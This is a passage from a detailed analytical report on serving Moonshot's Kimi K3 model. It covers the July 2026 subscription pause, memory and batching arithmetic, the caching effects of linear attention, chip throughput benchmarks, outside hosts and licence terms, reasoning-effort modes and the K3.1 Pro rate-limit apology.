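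Slowness was a more common complaint than outright refusal. According to Shen, many users found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives its speed as 62 tokens, or roughly 46 English words, per second. That is far faster than anyone reads, so the wait comes mostly from the reasoning K3 does before it answers. At that speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about two minutes and 40 seconds, even with no queue.

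K3 took an average of nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of office work such as preparing spreadsheets from large collections of files. It came second, scoring 1,543 against 1,574 for Fable 5. The result came out on 21 July, during the shortage, and crowded servers may have lengthened the times. But K3 was reasoning at maximum effort through thousands of complex files, which would be slow even without crowding.

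This makes slow output weak evidence of a chip shortage. Moonshot may have been putting more users into each batch, which slows output for all of them, or K3 may have generated long reasoning before it answered. Telling these apart would require sending the same request at busy and quiet hours and comparing the time per token. The messages about too many users are better evidence of congestion because long reasoning alone would not produce them.

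### What Moonshot did not disclose

Moonshot never said how many GPUs it had for K3, how many people were using the model, how many requests they sent or how many it refused. It also didn't publish the demand forecast that had been exceeded. The notice is consistent with an extraordinary surge bringing a large cluster close to its limit, or a fairly ordinary surge doing the same to a small one.

"Close to the limits" is also vague. It could reasonably describe 90% of capacity or 99%, and waits are far longer at 99%. Moonshot did not say whether it meant the average over the weekend or only the busiest hours. If the cluster was full every afternoon but half empty every night, limits at peak times, like those Anthropic had tried in March, would have made more sense than a complete stop to sales.

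Revenue figures give a rough estimate of how many members Moonshot had before the launch. Insiders put annual recurring revenue at $300 million in June, and memberships made up at most about 30% of revenue in July. If the same share applied in June, memberships brought in at most about $90 million a year, equivalent to about 395,000 people paying $19 a month. The true number would be lower if many had more expensive plans and higher if many paid discounted prices. The estimate excludes free users and everyone who joined between the launch and the evening of 19 July. The number who joined in that period would be the most useful figure for judging how sudden the surge was.

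## What it takes to serve Kimi K3

Kimi K3 needs about 1.56 terabytes (TB) of accelerator memory just to load, and it uses that memory efficiently only when serving hundreds of requests at once. Its design lets long sessions stay open with fewer resources but complicates the caching that coding agents depend on.

### Total and active parameters

K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses 104.2 billion of them for each token. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* takes these figures from the technical report that Moonshot published with the weights on 27 July. Each token passes through 93 layers. Every layer has an attention part, which draws on earlier tokens. All but the first also have a pool of 896 experts, from which a router picks 16 for each token. Two shared experts in each pool process every token, according to Moonshot AI's model card. A session can hold 1,048,576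 tokens.

At launch, Moonshot published K3's total parameter count and number of experts, but not its number of active parameters. Early outside estimates put the active parameters at about 50 billion, by multiplying the 2.8 trillion total by 16/896, the share of routed experts that each token uses. That calculation treats the whole model as routed experts. Each routed expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or 33 million parameters, so 16 experts in each of 92 layers come to 48.6 billion. The other 55.6 billion active parameters are in the attention components, the shared experts and a few smaller components that every token uses. K3 therefore needs about twice as much arithmetic per token as the early estimates implied.

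### Fitting the weights in memory

The routed experts hold 2.72 trillion parameters, about 98% of the model. Moonshot stores them in MXFP4, a format that uses four bits per number plus an eight-bit scaling factor for each group of 32 numbers. That averages 4.25 bits per parameter, or 1,446 gigabytes (GB) in total. The remaining parameters, roughly 57 billion, stay at 16 bits and add about 115 GB, which brings the model to 1.56 TB. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, a small hosting company that put K3 online the day the weights came out, reports the same size for the downloaded files.

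| Accelerators | Total memory | Left after the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100 | 640 GB | Does not fit |
| 8 H200 | 1,128 GB | Does not fit |
| 8 B200 | 1,536 GB | Does not fit, by about 24 GB |
| 16 H200 | 2,256 GB | 696 GB |
| 8 B300 | 2,304 GB | 744 GB |
| 64 B300 | 18,432 GB | 16,872 GB |

All of these are Nvidia chips, from the older Hopper generation (H100 and H200) and the newer Blackwell generation (B200 and B300). An ordinary eight-chip Hopper server cannot hold K3, contrary to an early press estimate. The last column is optimistic because the leftover space has to hold working memory for the calculations as well as every user's cache.

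Public software supports the smaller configurations that can fit the model. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* gives the minimum as eight B300s or 16 B200s. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the documentation for another widely used open-source serving program, lists recipes for 16 H200s and 32 H100s. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, eight times as many as the smallest workable server, for reasons related to batching.

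### Batching with 896 experts

A dense model reads all its weights at every step, whatever the batch size, but K3 reads only the experts that someone in the batch needs. This greatly reduces the reading for a single user. As more users join the batch, they need more of the experts between them, so K3 has to read more at each step.

If the router chose experts uniformly and independently for each token, the expected share of a layer's experts in use would be

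1 − (1 − 16/896)^batch size

The table applies this share to the 1,446 GB of routed experts and adds 111 GB for the parameters that every token uses.

| Users in the batch | Experts in use per layer | Weights read per step | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 137 GB | 137 GB |
| 16 | 25% | 470 GB | 30 GB |
| 64 | 68% | 1,100 GB | 17 GB |
| 256 | 99% | 1,540 GB | 6 GB |
| 1,024 | 100% | 1,560 GB | 1.5 GB |

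Going from one user to 64 cuts the reading per token by a factor of eight, compared with 64 for a dense model. Beyond about 256 users, nearly all the experts are already in use, so each doubling of the batch halves the reading per token. These figures are based on even routing, but in practice some experts are used more than others. Users with similar tasks may need the same experts, which saves some reading, but the chip that holds the most popular experts then has the most work and the other chips have to wait for it.

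The batch has to be larger still before arithmetic takes as long as reading. Suppose a chip reads 8 trillion bytes a second, roughly the speed of a B200 or B300, and performs 3 quadrillion operations a second, a rough average for K3's mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit work. By Erdil's formula, the two then take equal time at about 2,800 users, regardless of how many identical chips share the job. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, that happened at 300 users. With K3, the chips have to read 2.78 trillion parameters but calculate with only 104 billion for each token, so it takes many more tokens to keep their arithmetic units busy.

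Serving can be profitable well before that point. *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that a large cloud company pays $2.26 an hour to own and run a B300. Eight of them cost about $18 an hour, so at K3's price of $15 per million output tokens, they break even at 335 tokens a second. With vLLM, a single user on eight GB300s, a close relative of the B300, received 111 tokens a second, so a server with one customer would lose money. Umans got 552 tokens a second from eight B300s with 16 requests at once, well above the 335 needed, even without counting payments for input. This comparison leaves out the costs of staff, training and free users.

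### Why Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators

Eight B300s sharing one copy of the model have 93 GB each left after the weights. If 64 share one copy, each has 264 GB left. With eight times as many chips, the total space for users' sessions is almost 23 times as large, which makes the large batches possible.

Spreading the weights across more chips also makes reading them faster. At large batch sizes, each step uses nearly all the weights. Eight chips, each reading 8 trillion bytes a second, need about 24 milliseconds to read 1.56 TB, which limits each user to about 41 tokens a second. Sixty-four chips, each holding an equal share, need about 3 milliseconds. Communication and other overheads keep real services far below the speed this would allow, but the eight-chip limit is low enough to affect the speed users get.

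In practice, operators give up part of these gains. A common setup spreads the experts over all the chips, while each chip handles attention for its own group of users. Every chip then needs a copy of the attention weights, which is about 72 GB according to *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* by LMSYS, the group that develops SGLang. On 64 chips the copies would take up 4.6 TB, which still leaves more than 16 times as much room for sessions as a single eight-chip server has.

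Spreading the experts also creates traffic between chips, because in each of 92 layers, tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts and the results have to travel back. Ordinary network links between servers are slow enough to cancel much of the benefit. Moonshot AI says inference becomes more efficient when more chips share very fast links, so it recommends "supernode configurations", which join 64 or more accelerators this way.

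Published tests don't establish whether 64 accelerators is the right number. LMSYS measured 2,633 tokens a second per accelerator on 32 accelerators, half for prefill and half for decode. SGLang's documentation reports about 3,000 per accelerator on 64, but that run had prefix caching off, and the documentation doesn't compare the two layouts directly. A company can clearly serve K3 on fewer chips than Moonshot recommends, but with fewer users per chip or slower answers.

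### Memory in long sessions

Most of K3's attention layers do without a KV cache. In ordinary attention, the model compares a vector for the current token, called the query, with the stored key of every earlier token and uses the results to weight their values. In linear attention, the weight is simply the product of query and key, and the sum can be rearranged:

Σ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ = qᵀ (Σ kᵢ vᵢᵀ)

The part in brackets on the right does not involve the query, so the model can add each new token's contribution to a running matrix and then discard that token's key and value. In K3, each attention head keeps a 128-by-128 matrix, which stays that size even after a million tokens.

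If the matrix only accumulated values, they would soon blur together. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), Moonshot's version of the method, first fades each of the matrix's 128 rows at its own rate, which depends on the current token. It then looks up the value the matrix returns for the new key, removes some or all of it and writes the new value in its place. For example, if a program changes a variable from 3 to 5, this step helps the model retrieve 5 instead of a mixture of the two.

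Even so, a fixed amount of memory cannot preserve every detail of a long text. K3 therefore uses KDA in 69 of its 93 layers and keeps full attention in the other 24. Those 24 use a compressed format, multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number the cache grows by

24 layers × 576 × 2 bytes = 27,648 bytes per token

The KDA matrices add a fixed amount of memory to each session. codepointer calculates 232 megabytes (MB) at 16-bit precision, and the 32-bit version in common serving software takes about 450 MB. A session of 128,000 tokens needs about 4 GB in total, less than a tenth of what the much smaller LLaMA-2 70B would need. At a million tokens, K3 needs about 29 GB, compared with 112 GB if all 93 layers used MLA.

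The KDA matrices take up the same amount of memory however short a session is, so K3 uses more memory than an all-MLA design until the session reaches about 2,900 tokens at 16-bit precision, or about 5,700 at 32-bit. SGLang also reserves several copies of the matrices per request for its prefix cache. In its documented B300 configuration, these copies limit an eight-chip server to 101 simultaneous requests, even if each is only a few lines long.

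The saving in long sessions also depends on how the operator divides the model across chips. If each layer is split across eight chips by attention head, every chip must store a full copy of the MLA cache, because all the heads share it. LMSYS instead stored the cache for every eighth token on each chip, which raised the capacity of eight GB300s from 1.5 million tokens to 12.2 million. When LMSYS replayed real coding sessions, output collapsed at 16 simultaneous sessions with full copies, but reached 541 tokens a second at 48 sessions with the divided cache.

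### Reusing earlier work

KDA makes it harder for a server to reuse its work on text it has already processed. Suppose a server has processed a 50,000-token request, and a new request begins with the same 40,000 tokens. In the MLA layers, the server can keep the entries for those 40,000 tokens and ignore the rest. But the KDA matrices also include information from the last 10,000 tokens, which the server cannot remove. It needs a copy of the matrices saved at or before token 40,000.

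Saving a copy after every token would take too much memory, since a thousand copies at 450 MB each would fill 450 GB. vLLM can instead save one every 32,768 tokens. In the example, the server would resume from token 32,768 and reprocess 7,232 tokens. Copies at this spacing still take about half as much memory as the MLA cache for the same text.

Serving software tries to save the copies it will need. vLLM saves one at the end of each prompt, because an agent's next request usually begins by repeating the previous request. It can also save a copy when a prompt's opening appears for the second time, which covers instructions or files that many requests share. Moonshot and the vLLM developers had to redesign the cache to make this work. Under the older design, the server stored KDA matrices in large blocks and could match only whole blocks, so two requests with almost identical prompts could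 fail to share anything (vLLM, 2026).

In an example from the technical report, retold by codepointer, a coding request arrives with 400,000 tokens from earlier turns and 4,000 new ones. If the server finds the earlier work in its cache, it processes only the 4,000 new tokens. Otherwise it processes all 404,000. Moonshot therefore sends each session to the cluster that holds its cache, with a second cluster as a backup. This makes spare capacity harder to use, because an idle cluster that takes over a session may have to reprocess it from the first token.

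If the cache is too small, adding a few sessions can abruptly multiply the server's work for all of them. SemiAnalysis, in *Kimi K3* (2026), replayed recorded coding sessions on eight B300s, which had room for 3.25 million tokens of cache after loading the weights. Throughput rose until eight sessions were running at once. Above that, the server had to remove some sessions' cached work to make room for others, and the share of input it could reuse fell below 10%, although 95% was theoretically possible. The median request in this test has 142,000 input tokens, of which the server processes about 7,000 with 95% reuse and about 128,000, or 18 times as many, with 10%. Operators can reduce the effect by moving idle caches to the server's ordinary memory, as Umans did, or by refusing new sessions earlier.

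Moonshot reported a cache hit rate of over 90% for coding in its launch post, before the surge. If its caches overflowed that weekend, the rate would have fallen when capacity was scarcest.

### What the cache does to the price

API customers pay $3 per million input tokens that K3 has to process and $0.30 per million that it finds in the cache. At a 90% hit rate, the average input price is

0.9 × $0.30 + 0.1 × $3 = $0.57 per million tokens

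An agent request of the median size in SemiAnalysis' test, with 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, would cost 8.8 cents at this rate and 43 cents without a cache. Output accounts for less than a cent in either case, although an output token costs 26 times as much as the average input token at that hit rate.

In chat, by contrast, output makes up most of the cost. A question with 2,000 tokens of new input and 3,300 tokens of reasoning and answer costs about 5.6 cents, of which 5 cents is for output. Shorter reasoning would save a chat user most of the bill, while a programmer gains more from a reliable cache.

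### Measured speed and throughput

Most headline figures measure speed for a single user rather than capacity for many. At launch, vLLM gave one user 118 tokens a second on 16 GB300s. It reached 370 with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and K3 checks them all in one pass. LMSYS raised its single-user speed from 44 to about 113 tokens a second through a long series of software changes, then to 423 by adding its own draft model.

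Speculative decoding helps a single user because the chips have spare computing capacity. On a busy server, checking guesses that are then rejected takes processing time from other users. When Umans tried it on 16 B200s with eight coding sessions at once, total output fell by 27%. In the SGLang version Umans used, K3 checked eight positions to keep an average of 1.2 tokens, and the draft model's data left room for only a fifth as much cache. LMSYS had reported when the weights came out that dropping unpromising guesses before the check makes the method much more efficient at large batch sizes, but that feature was not yet ready for Umans's configuration. Even so, tripling single-user speed is unlikely to triple the capacity of a service short of chips.

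Two sets of tests measure capacity under coding work. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026) ranks chips by throughput when each user receives 50 tokens a second, using results up to 21 August. It draws on AgentX, a benchmark that replays 393 recorded Claude Code sessions, 44% of which include subagents working in parallel (SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*). Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* documentation reports tests with shorter requests, which have a median of 64,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, with a 90% hit rate. These tests target 50 tokens a second per user and a first token within five seconds.

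| Chip | SemiAnalysis: total tokens per second per chip | Nvidia: output tokens per second per chip | Nvidia: simultaneous users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 8,047 | 91.3 | 36 on 16 chips |
| B300 | 6,083 | – | – |
| GB200 | 4,579 | 32.9 | 28 on 32 chips |
| B200 | 3,976 | – | – |
| AMD MI355X | 1,622 | – | – |
| H200 | – | 3.5 | 4 on 32 chips |

The two throughput columns seem to conflict because they count different things. SemiAnalysis counts both input and output tokens, and most of the input comes from the cache. At the benchmark's median request size, about one token in 320 is output, so 8,047 total tokens a second correspond to roughly 25 output tokens a second. Nvidia's figure for the same chip is higher mainly because its requests are shorter, but Nvidia also set the success rate of the draft model's guesses in advance instead of measuring it. Nvidia's H200 test had no draft model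 and missed the speed target, at 40 tokens a second.

Later SemiAnalysis results support Moonshot's advice about fast links. The B300 and GB300 contain nearly the same GPU, but the GB300 comes in racks that join 72 of them. At 50 tokens per second per user, the GB300 led by 32%. At about 100, it produced 11,814 total tokens per second per chip (SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*), compared with 4,098 for the B300. Some of that gap may come from software, since the rack systems also use a different serving setup.

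Software explains part of the H200's poor showing. In the same comparison, the GB300 delivers 169 times as much per chip, but the H200 was serving only about one session. Nvidia measured a 26-fold gap in its own tests. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes the result partly to K3's size and partly to the fact that nobody had written the tuned vLLM code that K3 needs on Hopper chips such as the H200. A year earlier, 128 H200s had served Moonshot's one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 at 288,000 output tokens a second, or 2,250 per chip, according to the Mooncake project. The figures are not directly comparable, because K2 is a smaller model and the project's summary does not give the length of the requests, but they show that Hopper chips can serve a large mixture-of-experts model at high volume after enough work.

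Moonshot had probably done some of that work for K3. In its launch post, it reported testing models on writing faster code for K3's attention layers on Hopper GPUs, and said an early version of K3 had done most of its team's work of this kind. The public H200 results therefore probably understate what Moonshot could get from the same chips.

Performance also improved quickly after the weights came out. Serving K3 on AMD's MI355X cost $0.26 per million total tokens in the August ranking and $0.048 in a later SemiAnalysis comparison, at a slightly higher speed per user. In the meantime, AMD had developed its own serving software for K3. Benchmarks from the autumn are therefore a poor guide to what a given number of chips could do in July.

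### How many users one unit can serve

None of these tests measures a full 64-chip unit with real customers, so any estimate depends on assumptions. For coding agents, these are reasonable ones:

- **Hardware:** 64 GB300s, run as four separate groups of 16, with no extra gain from linking all 64.
- **Requests:** 64,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, with 90% of the input in the cache, as in Nvidia's test.
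- **Service:** about 55 tokens a second for each agent, the speed Nvidia measured.
- **Activity:** each agent waits for K3 half the time and spends the other half running programs, tests and searches.

Nvidia served 36 simultaneous users on 16 chips, so four such groups could serve 144 agents that hardly ever pause. If each agent needs K3 only half the time, the four groups can support about 290.

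The result depends on how long sessions are and what speed users will accept. SemiAnalysis' first B300 test, with requests more than twice as long, suggests only about 64 continuously working agents per 64 chips. The LMSYS test scales to 384 agents, but each would average only 11 tokens a second. The type of chip matters even more. Nvidia's results give 56 continuously working agents on 64 GB200s and eight on 64 H200s, or about 110 and 16 if the agents pause half the time.

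For chat, the closest test is Umans' run on 16 B300s, with eight for prefill and eight for decode. It produced 1,163 output tokens a second while 64 users each received at least 32. The assumptions are:

- **Hardware:** 64 B300s in four such groups, for a total of 4,652 output tokens a second.
- **Requests:** 8,192 input tokens, none of them in the cache, as in Umans' test.
- **Activity:** each active user sends one message every five minutes.
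- **Answers:** either 1,000 tokens including reasoning, as in the test, or 3,300, as in the earlier example of a simple question at maximum effort.

With 1,000-token answers, the unit can handle 4.65 messages a second, or about 1,400 active users. With 3,300-token answers, it can handle about 420 active users. The second figure is probably somewhat low, because longer answers leave the prefill chips partly idle and an operator could reassign some of them. Many chat messages also have far fewer than 8,192 tokens of new input. If 5% of subscribers are active at the busiest time, the unit could support roughly 28,000 chat subscribers with the shorter answers and 8,500 with the longer ones. Launching K3 with only maximum effort could therefore have greatly reduced Moonshot's chat capacity.

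The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many chips Kimi Code might need. Moonshot had perhaps 395,000 members before the launch, if all its membership revenue came from $19 plans. If 1% of them each ran one agent at the same time, there would be 3,950 agents. Serving them would take about 870 GB300s at 290 agents per unit. It would take nearly 16,000 H200s at 16 agents per unit, the rate with public software, though Moonshot's own software would probably have reduced that number considerably.

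## Outside hosts, reopened subscriptions and new limits, 27 July to December 2026

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, eight days after it stopped selling new memberships. Any company with enough accelerators could then run the model and sell access to it. By November, other companies were handling most of the K3 traffic on OpenRouter. These companies could do much less for people who wanted Kimi's own apps, and Moonshot had to limit its members again when it launched a successor in October.

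### Using chips that other companies own

Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, made the case for this kind of relief in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. "By open-weighting it, you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity," Chan said, meaning capacity that other companies have already paid for. A company that can't serve every user can spread its model this way while still selling its own API and subscriptions. Chan thinks US export controls make the strategy more attractive to Chinese companies but don't fully explain it.

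The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* opened with "So much for the idea that open source cuts computing needs." Open source indeed doesn't cut the computing K3 needs. A token takes the same calculations in Amazon's data centre as in Moonshot's, and the total number of chips may even rise, because a small host may have too few users to fill its batches. But Chan's argument is about who supplies the chips, not how many the model needs. The July pause did not test that argument, because nobody outside Moonshot could run K3 yet.

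Outside hosts ease Moonshot's GPU shortage only if they take customers that Moonshot would otherwise have had to serve. Some of their customers would never have used Moonshot's API. Interconnected, a blog on technology policy, points out that some companies won't send sensitive data to systems that a Chinese company controls. Serving these customers elsewhere spreads K3 but doesn't free any of Moonshot's chips.

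### Hosts and prices

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter on the day the weights came out. Moonshot had been preparing the release with inference partners, and vLLM supported the model from the same day. Chan had expected large platforms such as Databricks to offer K3, and Databricks did, under terms that forbid customers from using the model's output to build competing models.

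Most of the first seven charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. They had little reason to undercut a supplier that was short of capacity. By 18 November, OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* listed 19 providers, some of which had cut their prices sharply. Several offered K3 in more than one version, making 28 offers in total. Ten of these still cost $3 and $15, but nine cost less than 50 cents per million tokens of new input.

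The cheapest of the popular offers charged 27.6 cents for new input, 13 cents for cached input and $9.60 for output. At those prices, the typical coding-agent request, with 90% of its input cached, would cost about 2.5 cents, compared with 8.8 cents at Moonshot. The cost of the chat question in the earlier example would fall less, from 5.6 cents to 3.2.

Some hosts also set prices by speed. Fireworks charged $4.50 and $22.50 for a faster version, according to LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Fast*. Doubleword's *Kimi K3* lists half-price tokens for customers who can wait up to 24 hours. A host can process these requests at night or between bursts of demand, when its chips would otherwise be idle. Moonshot faced the same peaks in demand in July, but a discount for waiting doesn't help chat users, who need a prompt reply.

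### Speed and reliability

Moonshot's own API was among the slowest places to use K3 in November. The table takes results for the maximum-effort version from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* as it stood on 24 November. It also includes Artificial Analysis' figures from a week earlier, which DeepInfra's *Kimi K3* (2026) reproduces. DeepInfra sells access to K3, but the comparison doesn't include its service.

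| Host | Tokens per second, 17 Nov | Seconds until the answer begins, 17 Nov | Seconds until the answer begins, 24 Nov | Failed requests, 24 Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | 227.6 | 10.3 | 34.5 | 2.6% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 165.4 | 17.1 | 19.6 | 0% |
| Baseten | 165.4 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 0% |
| Modal | 126.7 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 0% |
| Databricks | 116.6 | 25.3 | 18.5 | 0% |
| Parasail | 105.5 | 23.0 | 34.2 | 6.1% |
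| Makora | 81.1 | 35.4 | 36.5 | 0% |
| DigitalOcean | 47.2 | 64.1 | 39.6 | 0% |
| Moonshot | 46.6 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 8.8% |

The wait includes the time K3 spends reasoning before it answers. A request counts as failed if it ends in an error, a rate limit or a timeout, so Moonshot's 8.8% could include requests it deliberately turned away. Moonshot's failure rate was 0% a week earlier, and Nebius' wait more than tripled over the same week, so small differences between hosts mean little. Moonshot's low speed is less likely to be a passing fluctuation, since three of the other hosts were more than three times as fast.

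Artificial Analysis also gave each of the faster hosts a set of test questions, and all scored between 95% and 101% of its reference result, so they did not get their speed by serving a noticeably worse model. Databricks had the lowest score and also limited sessions to 205,000 tokens, about a fifth of what K3 can handle.

Moonshot's API had nevertheless become faster since the summer. In July, Artificial Analysis measured 32 tokens a second and an average wait of 144 seconds before the answer began. Another account of the launch put the speed at 62 tokens a second. The increase from 32 to 46.6 tokens a second would alone have cut the wait to about 99 seconds. The rest of the fall, to 54.8 seconds, must have come from shorter queues, less reasoning or a change in the tests. K3 may still have been slow in November because Moonshot was using its spare chips for its newer model.

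### How much traffic moved

OpenRouter publishes each offer's share of K3 tokens but doesn't identify the host. Moonshot charged $3 and $15, and the largest of the ten offers at those prices handled 19.7% of the tokens on 18 November. Other hosts therefore handled at least 80% if Moonshot had only one offer, and 55% even if all ten were Moonshot's.

Three days later, OpenRouter listed 20 providers. The largest of the ten offers at Moonshot's price had 9.1% of the tokens, and all ten together had about 28%. Over the same three days, the share of tokens going to offers with input below 50 cents rose from about 48% to 60%. Low prices attracted customers, but they weren't enough by themselves. On 18 November, the offer with the lowest output price, $9.50, was also the slowest, at 26 tokens a second, and had almost no traffic.

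These shares don't represent K3's use as a whole. People who buy through OpenRouter can switch hosts easily, and the service switches them automatically when a host returns an error. Customers with a direct Moonshot account would have to sign up elsewhere and change their software. The figures also leave out members of Kimi's own apps. Chan's argument holds up well for K3 on OpenRouter, where other companies did most of the computing. But how much computing this saved Moonshot is unknown, because there is no way to tell how many of the tokens at other hosts would have gone to Moonshot if it hadn't released the weights.

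The effect on reliability is clearer. In mid-July, if a K3 request failed at Moonshot, OpenRouter had no other company to send it to. By November, it could send K3 requests to any of about 20 companies.

### What the licence and the hardware limited

The weights were free to download, but running them was expensive. Even a single server with eight B300s costs a large cloud company about $13,000 a month, whether or not anyone uses it. So the outside capacity came from companies that already had many chips or could raise the money to rent them.

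The licence requires some of those companies to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3. The requirement applies to any company that sells "Model as a Service" if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months. That threshold counts all their revenue, not just revenue from K3. Moonshot defines Model as a Service as giving others access to a model in a way that lets them control its inputs, settings or training data.

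Moonshot made several exceptions:

- Companies can use K3 internally without an agreement, as long as nobody outside gets access to the model or its outputs.
- A company that builds K3 into a specific feature of its own product does not count as selling Model as a Service.
- Neither does one that only passes requests to a model hosted elsewhere, as OpenRouter does.
- Customers who use K3 through Moonshot or one of its certified partners don't have to meet the conditions themselves.

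A separate clause requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3". Moonshot's K2 licence had a similar naming rule but did not require hosts to make a deal.

Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it, and expects Moonshot to receive a share of the hosts' revenue. If so, Moonshot earned some revenue from customers it lacked the chips to serve, though the terms aren't public. The licence cannot have been much of an obstacle to the partners that were ready on 27 July, but it probably mattered more to companies that had not negotiated in advance.

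Moonshot's agreements with outside hosts also created a legal risk. Many of the hosts are American companies, which can buy the Nvidia chips that export controls keep from Moonshot. The agreements bring Moonshot revenue from American data centres, but they could also give the US government a way to cut it off. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that it is unclear whether courts would let the government ban the use of open weights, because downloading them might count as an exempt transfer of information. Interconnected points out that a contract with Moonshot is much easier to regulate. The Commerce Department could try to block it under a rule on technology transactions with "foreign adversary" entities, or the government could put Moonshot on a sanctions list.

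### What people shut out of the app gained

Someone who tried to buy a Kimi membership in late July could use K3 elsewhere once Moonshot released the weights, but usually had to pay by the token. That suited occasional users better than programmers who used coding agents heavily.

At least one host offered a subscription, which was closer to what Moonshot had stopped selling. GMI Cloud's *Kimi K3 is coming to GMI on Day 0* (2026), published three days before the weights were released, announced early access to a flat monthly plan for programmers that would include K3 and other open models. The plan could possibly replace Kimi Code, but not the Kimi website and app.

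People waiting for a Moonshot membership could benefit from outside hosts only indirectly, if API customers left Moonshot and it gave the freed chips to its apps. But the API brought in most of Moonshot's revenue, so the company had little reason to want many customers to leave. In the week the weights came out, Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reported that membership was still on a waiting list. It was right to say only that other hosts were "perhaps alleviating" the bottleneck.

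### Memberships after the pause

The July pause affected some existing customers too. Moonshot told 界面新闻, a Chinese news outlet, on 20 July that current members would renew automatically on their old plans. But those who had switched off automatic payment could not yet renew, and upgrades to more expensive plans were not yet available. 虎嗅网's *Kimi K3爆火，GPU先扛不住了* (2026), which carries the reply, adds that Moonshot would restore both gradually. Moonshot was not selling new plans because of the shortage and had not decided when it would.

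By then Moonshot had shown users a proposal to replace its 199-yuan monthly plan with one at 269 yuan and add a top plan at 1,399 yuan, along with the split between the apps and Kimi Code. Under the old system, according to 虎嗅网's *Kimi刚登顶，就跟Anthropic学坏了* (2026), K3 came with plans of 99 yuan a month and above, but its full million-token context required the 199-yuan plan, and only the 699-yuan plan allowed conversations of that length in the Kimi app.

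The proposal would have raised prices for heavy users of Kimi Code. The old 699-yuan plan included 60 times the basic coding quota. Under the new system, the same money would have bought the equivalent of 40 times, so each unit of quota would have cost 50% more. Moonshot would have had fewer tokens to produce for the same income, and a programmer who also wanted the apps would have paid for a second membership.

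Users accused Moonshot of charging more for less. Some were already angry that K3 used up their quotas so quickly, especially when it ran groups of agents on the website, and complained that even the 699-yuan plan did not support heavy use. By 21 July, Moonshot had admitted that it explained the change badly and had promised to revise it.

It is not clear when the waiting list ended, or whether the split plans went on sale at the prices Moonshot first proposed. In October, Moonshot wrote to subscribers on all its plans about a new problem, but it is not clear from this whether new customers could join freely by then.

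### Lower thinking effort

Moonshot delivered the shorter reasoning modes it had promised at launch. By November, its API customers could choose low, high or maximum effort, according to DeepInfra. The exact release date is uncertain, but Artificial Analysis was testing the low setting on Moonshot's API and six other hosts by 8 November.

K3 began answering much sooner at the low setting. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists a wait of 5.7 seconds on Databricks, compared with 18 to 25 seconds at maximum effort later in the month. On Nebius, the wait was 3.3 seconds instead of at least 10. Most of this time goes into reasoning, so the chips were producing far fewer tokens per question.

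How much quality users gave up depended on the task. These are Artificial Analysis scores that OpenRouter lists for the two settings:

| Test | Low effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 82.4% | 85.0% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.2% | 93.5% |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 31.8% | 52.1% |
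| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 25.0% | 46.9% |

K3's scores fell by only two or three points on the first two tests, but by about 40% or more on the last two. Moonshot could therefore have used low effort for many, though not all, everyday requests in July with little loss of quality for users.

In November, maximum effort was still the default on Moonshot's API, and customers could not turn reasoning off, though DeepInfra allowed this. The new modes saved GPU time only when customers or their software selected them.

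### The K3.1 Pro limits

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 24 October. It is the company's most capable model, in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and handles up to a million tokens at once, according to 凤凰网's *Kimi就K3.1 Pro限流致歉* (2026). Early on 26 October, Moonshot apologised because members had run into rate limits and the model had used up their quotas unnecessarily. "The problem was on our side," the company wrote in Chinese, and said it should have fixed the problem sooner. This was its third apology to Kimi users in about six months, after those in April and July.

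Every current member received a quarter of a month's quota, about a week's use, as compensation. A member who had used 60% of the month's quota went back to 35%, but one who had used 10% went back to zero, gaining only 10 points. Those who had used the most quota on the faulty settings got the most back, which was fair, but they were also the most likely to load the chips again immediately.

Moonshot also changed the model's settings to reduce unnecessary calls to subagents, the extra copies of a model that a lead agent sends off to do parts of a task, and to shorten its output. This creates capacity without new chips. Suppose a cluster can produce a million output tokens a minute, and a typical task uses a lead agent and seven subagents that write 5,000 tokens each:

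8 agents × 5,000 tokens = 40,000 tokens per task, or 25 tasks a minute

If the lead agent calls only three subagents and each agent writes 4,000 tokens, the same cluster can do much more:

4 agents × 4,000 tokens = 16,000 tokens per task, or 62.5 tasks a minute

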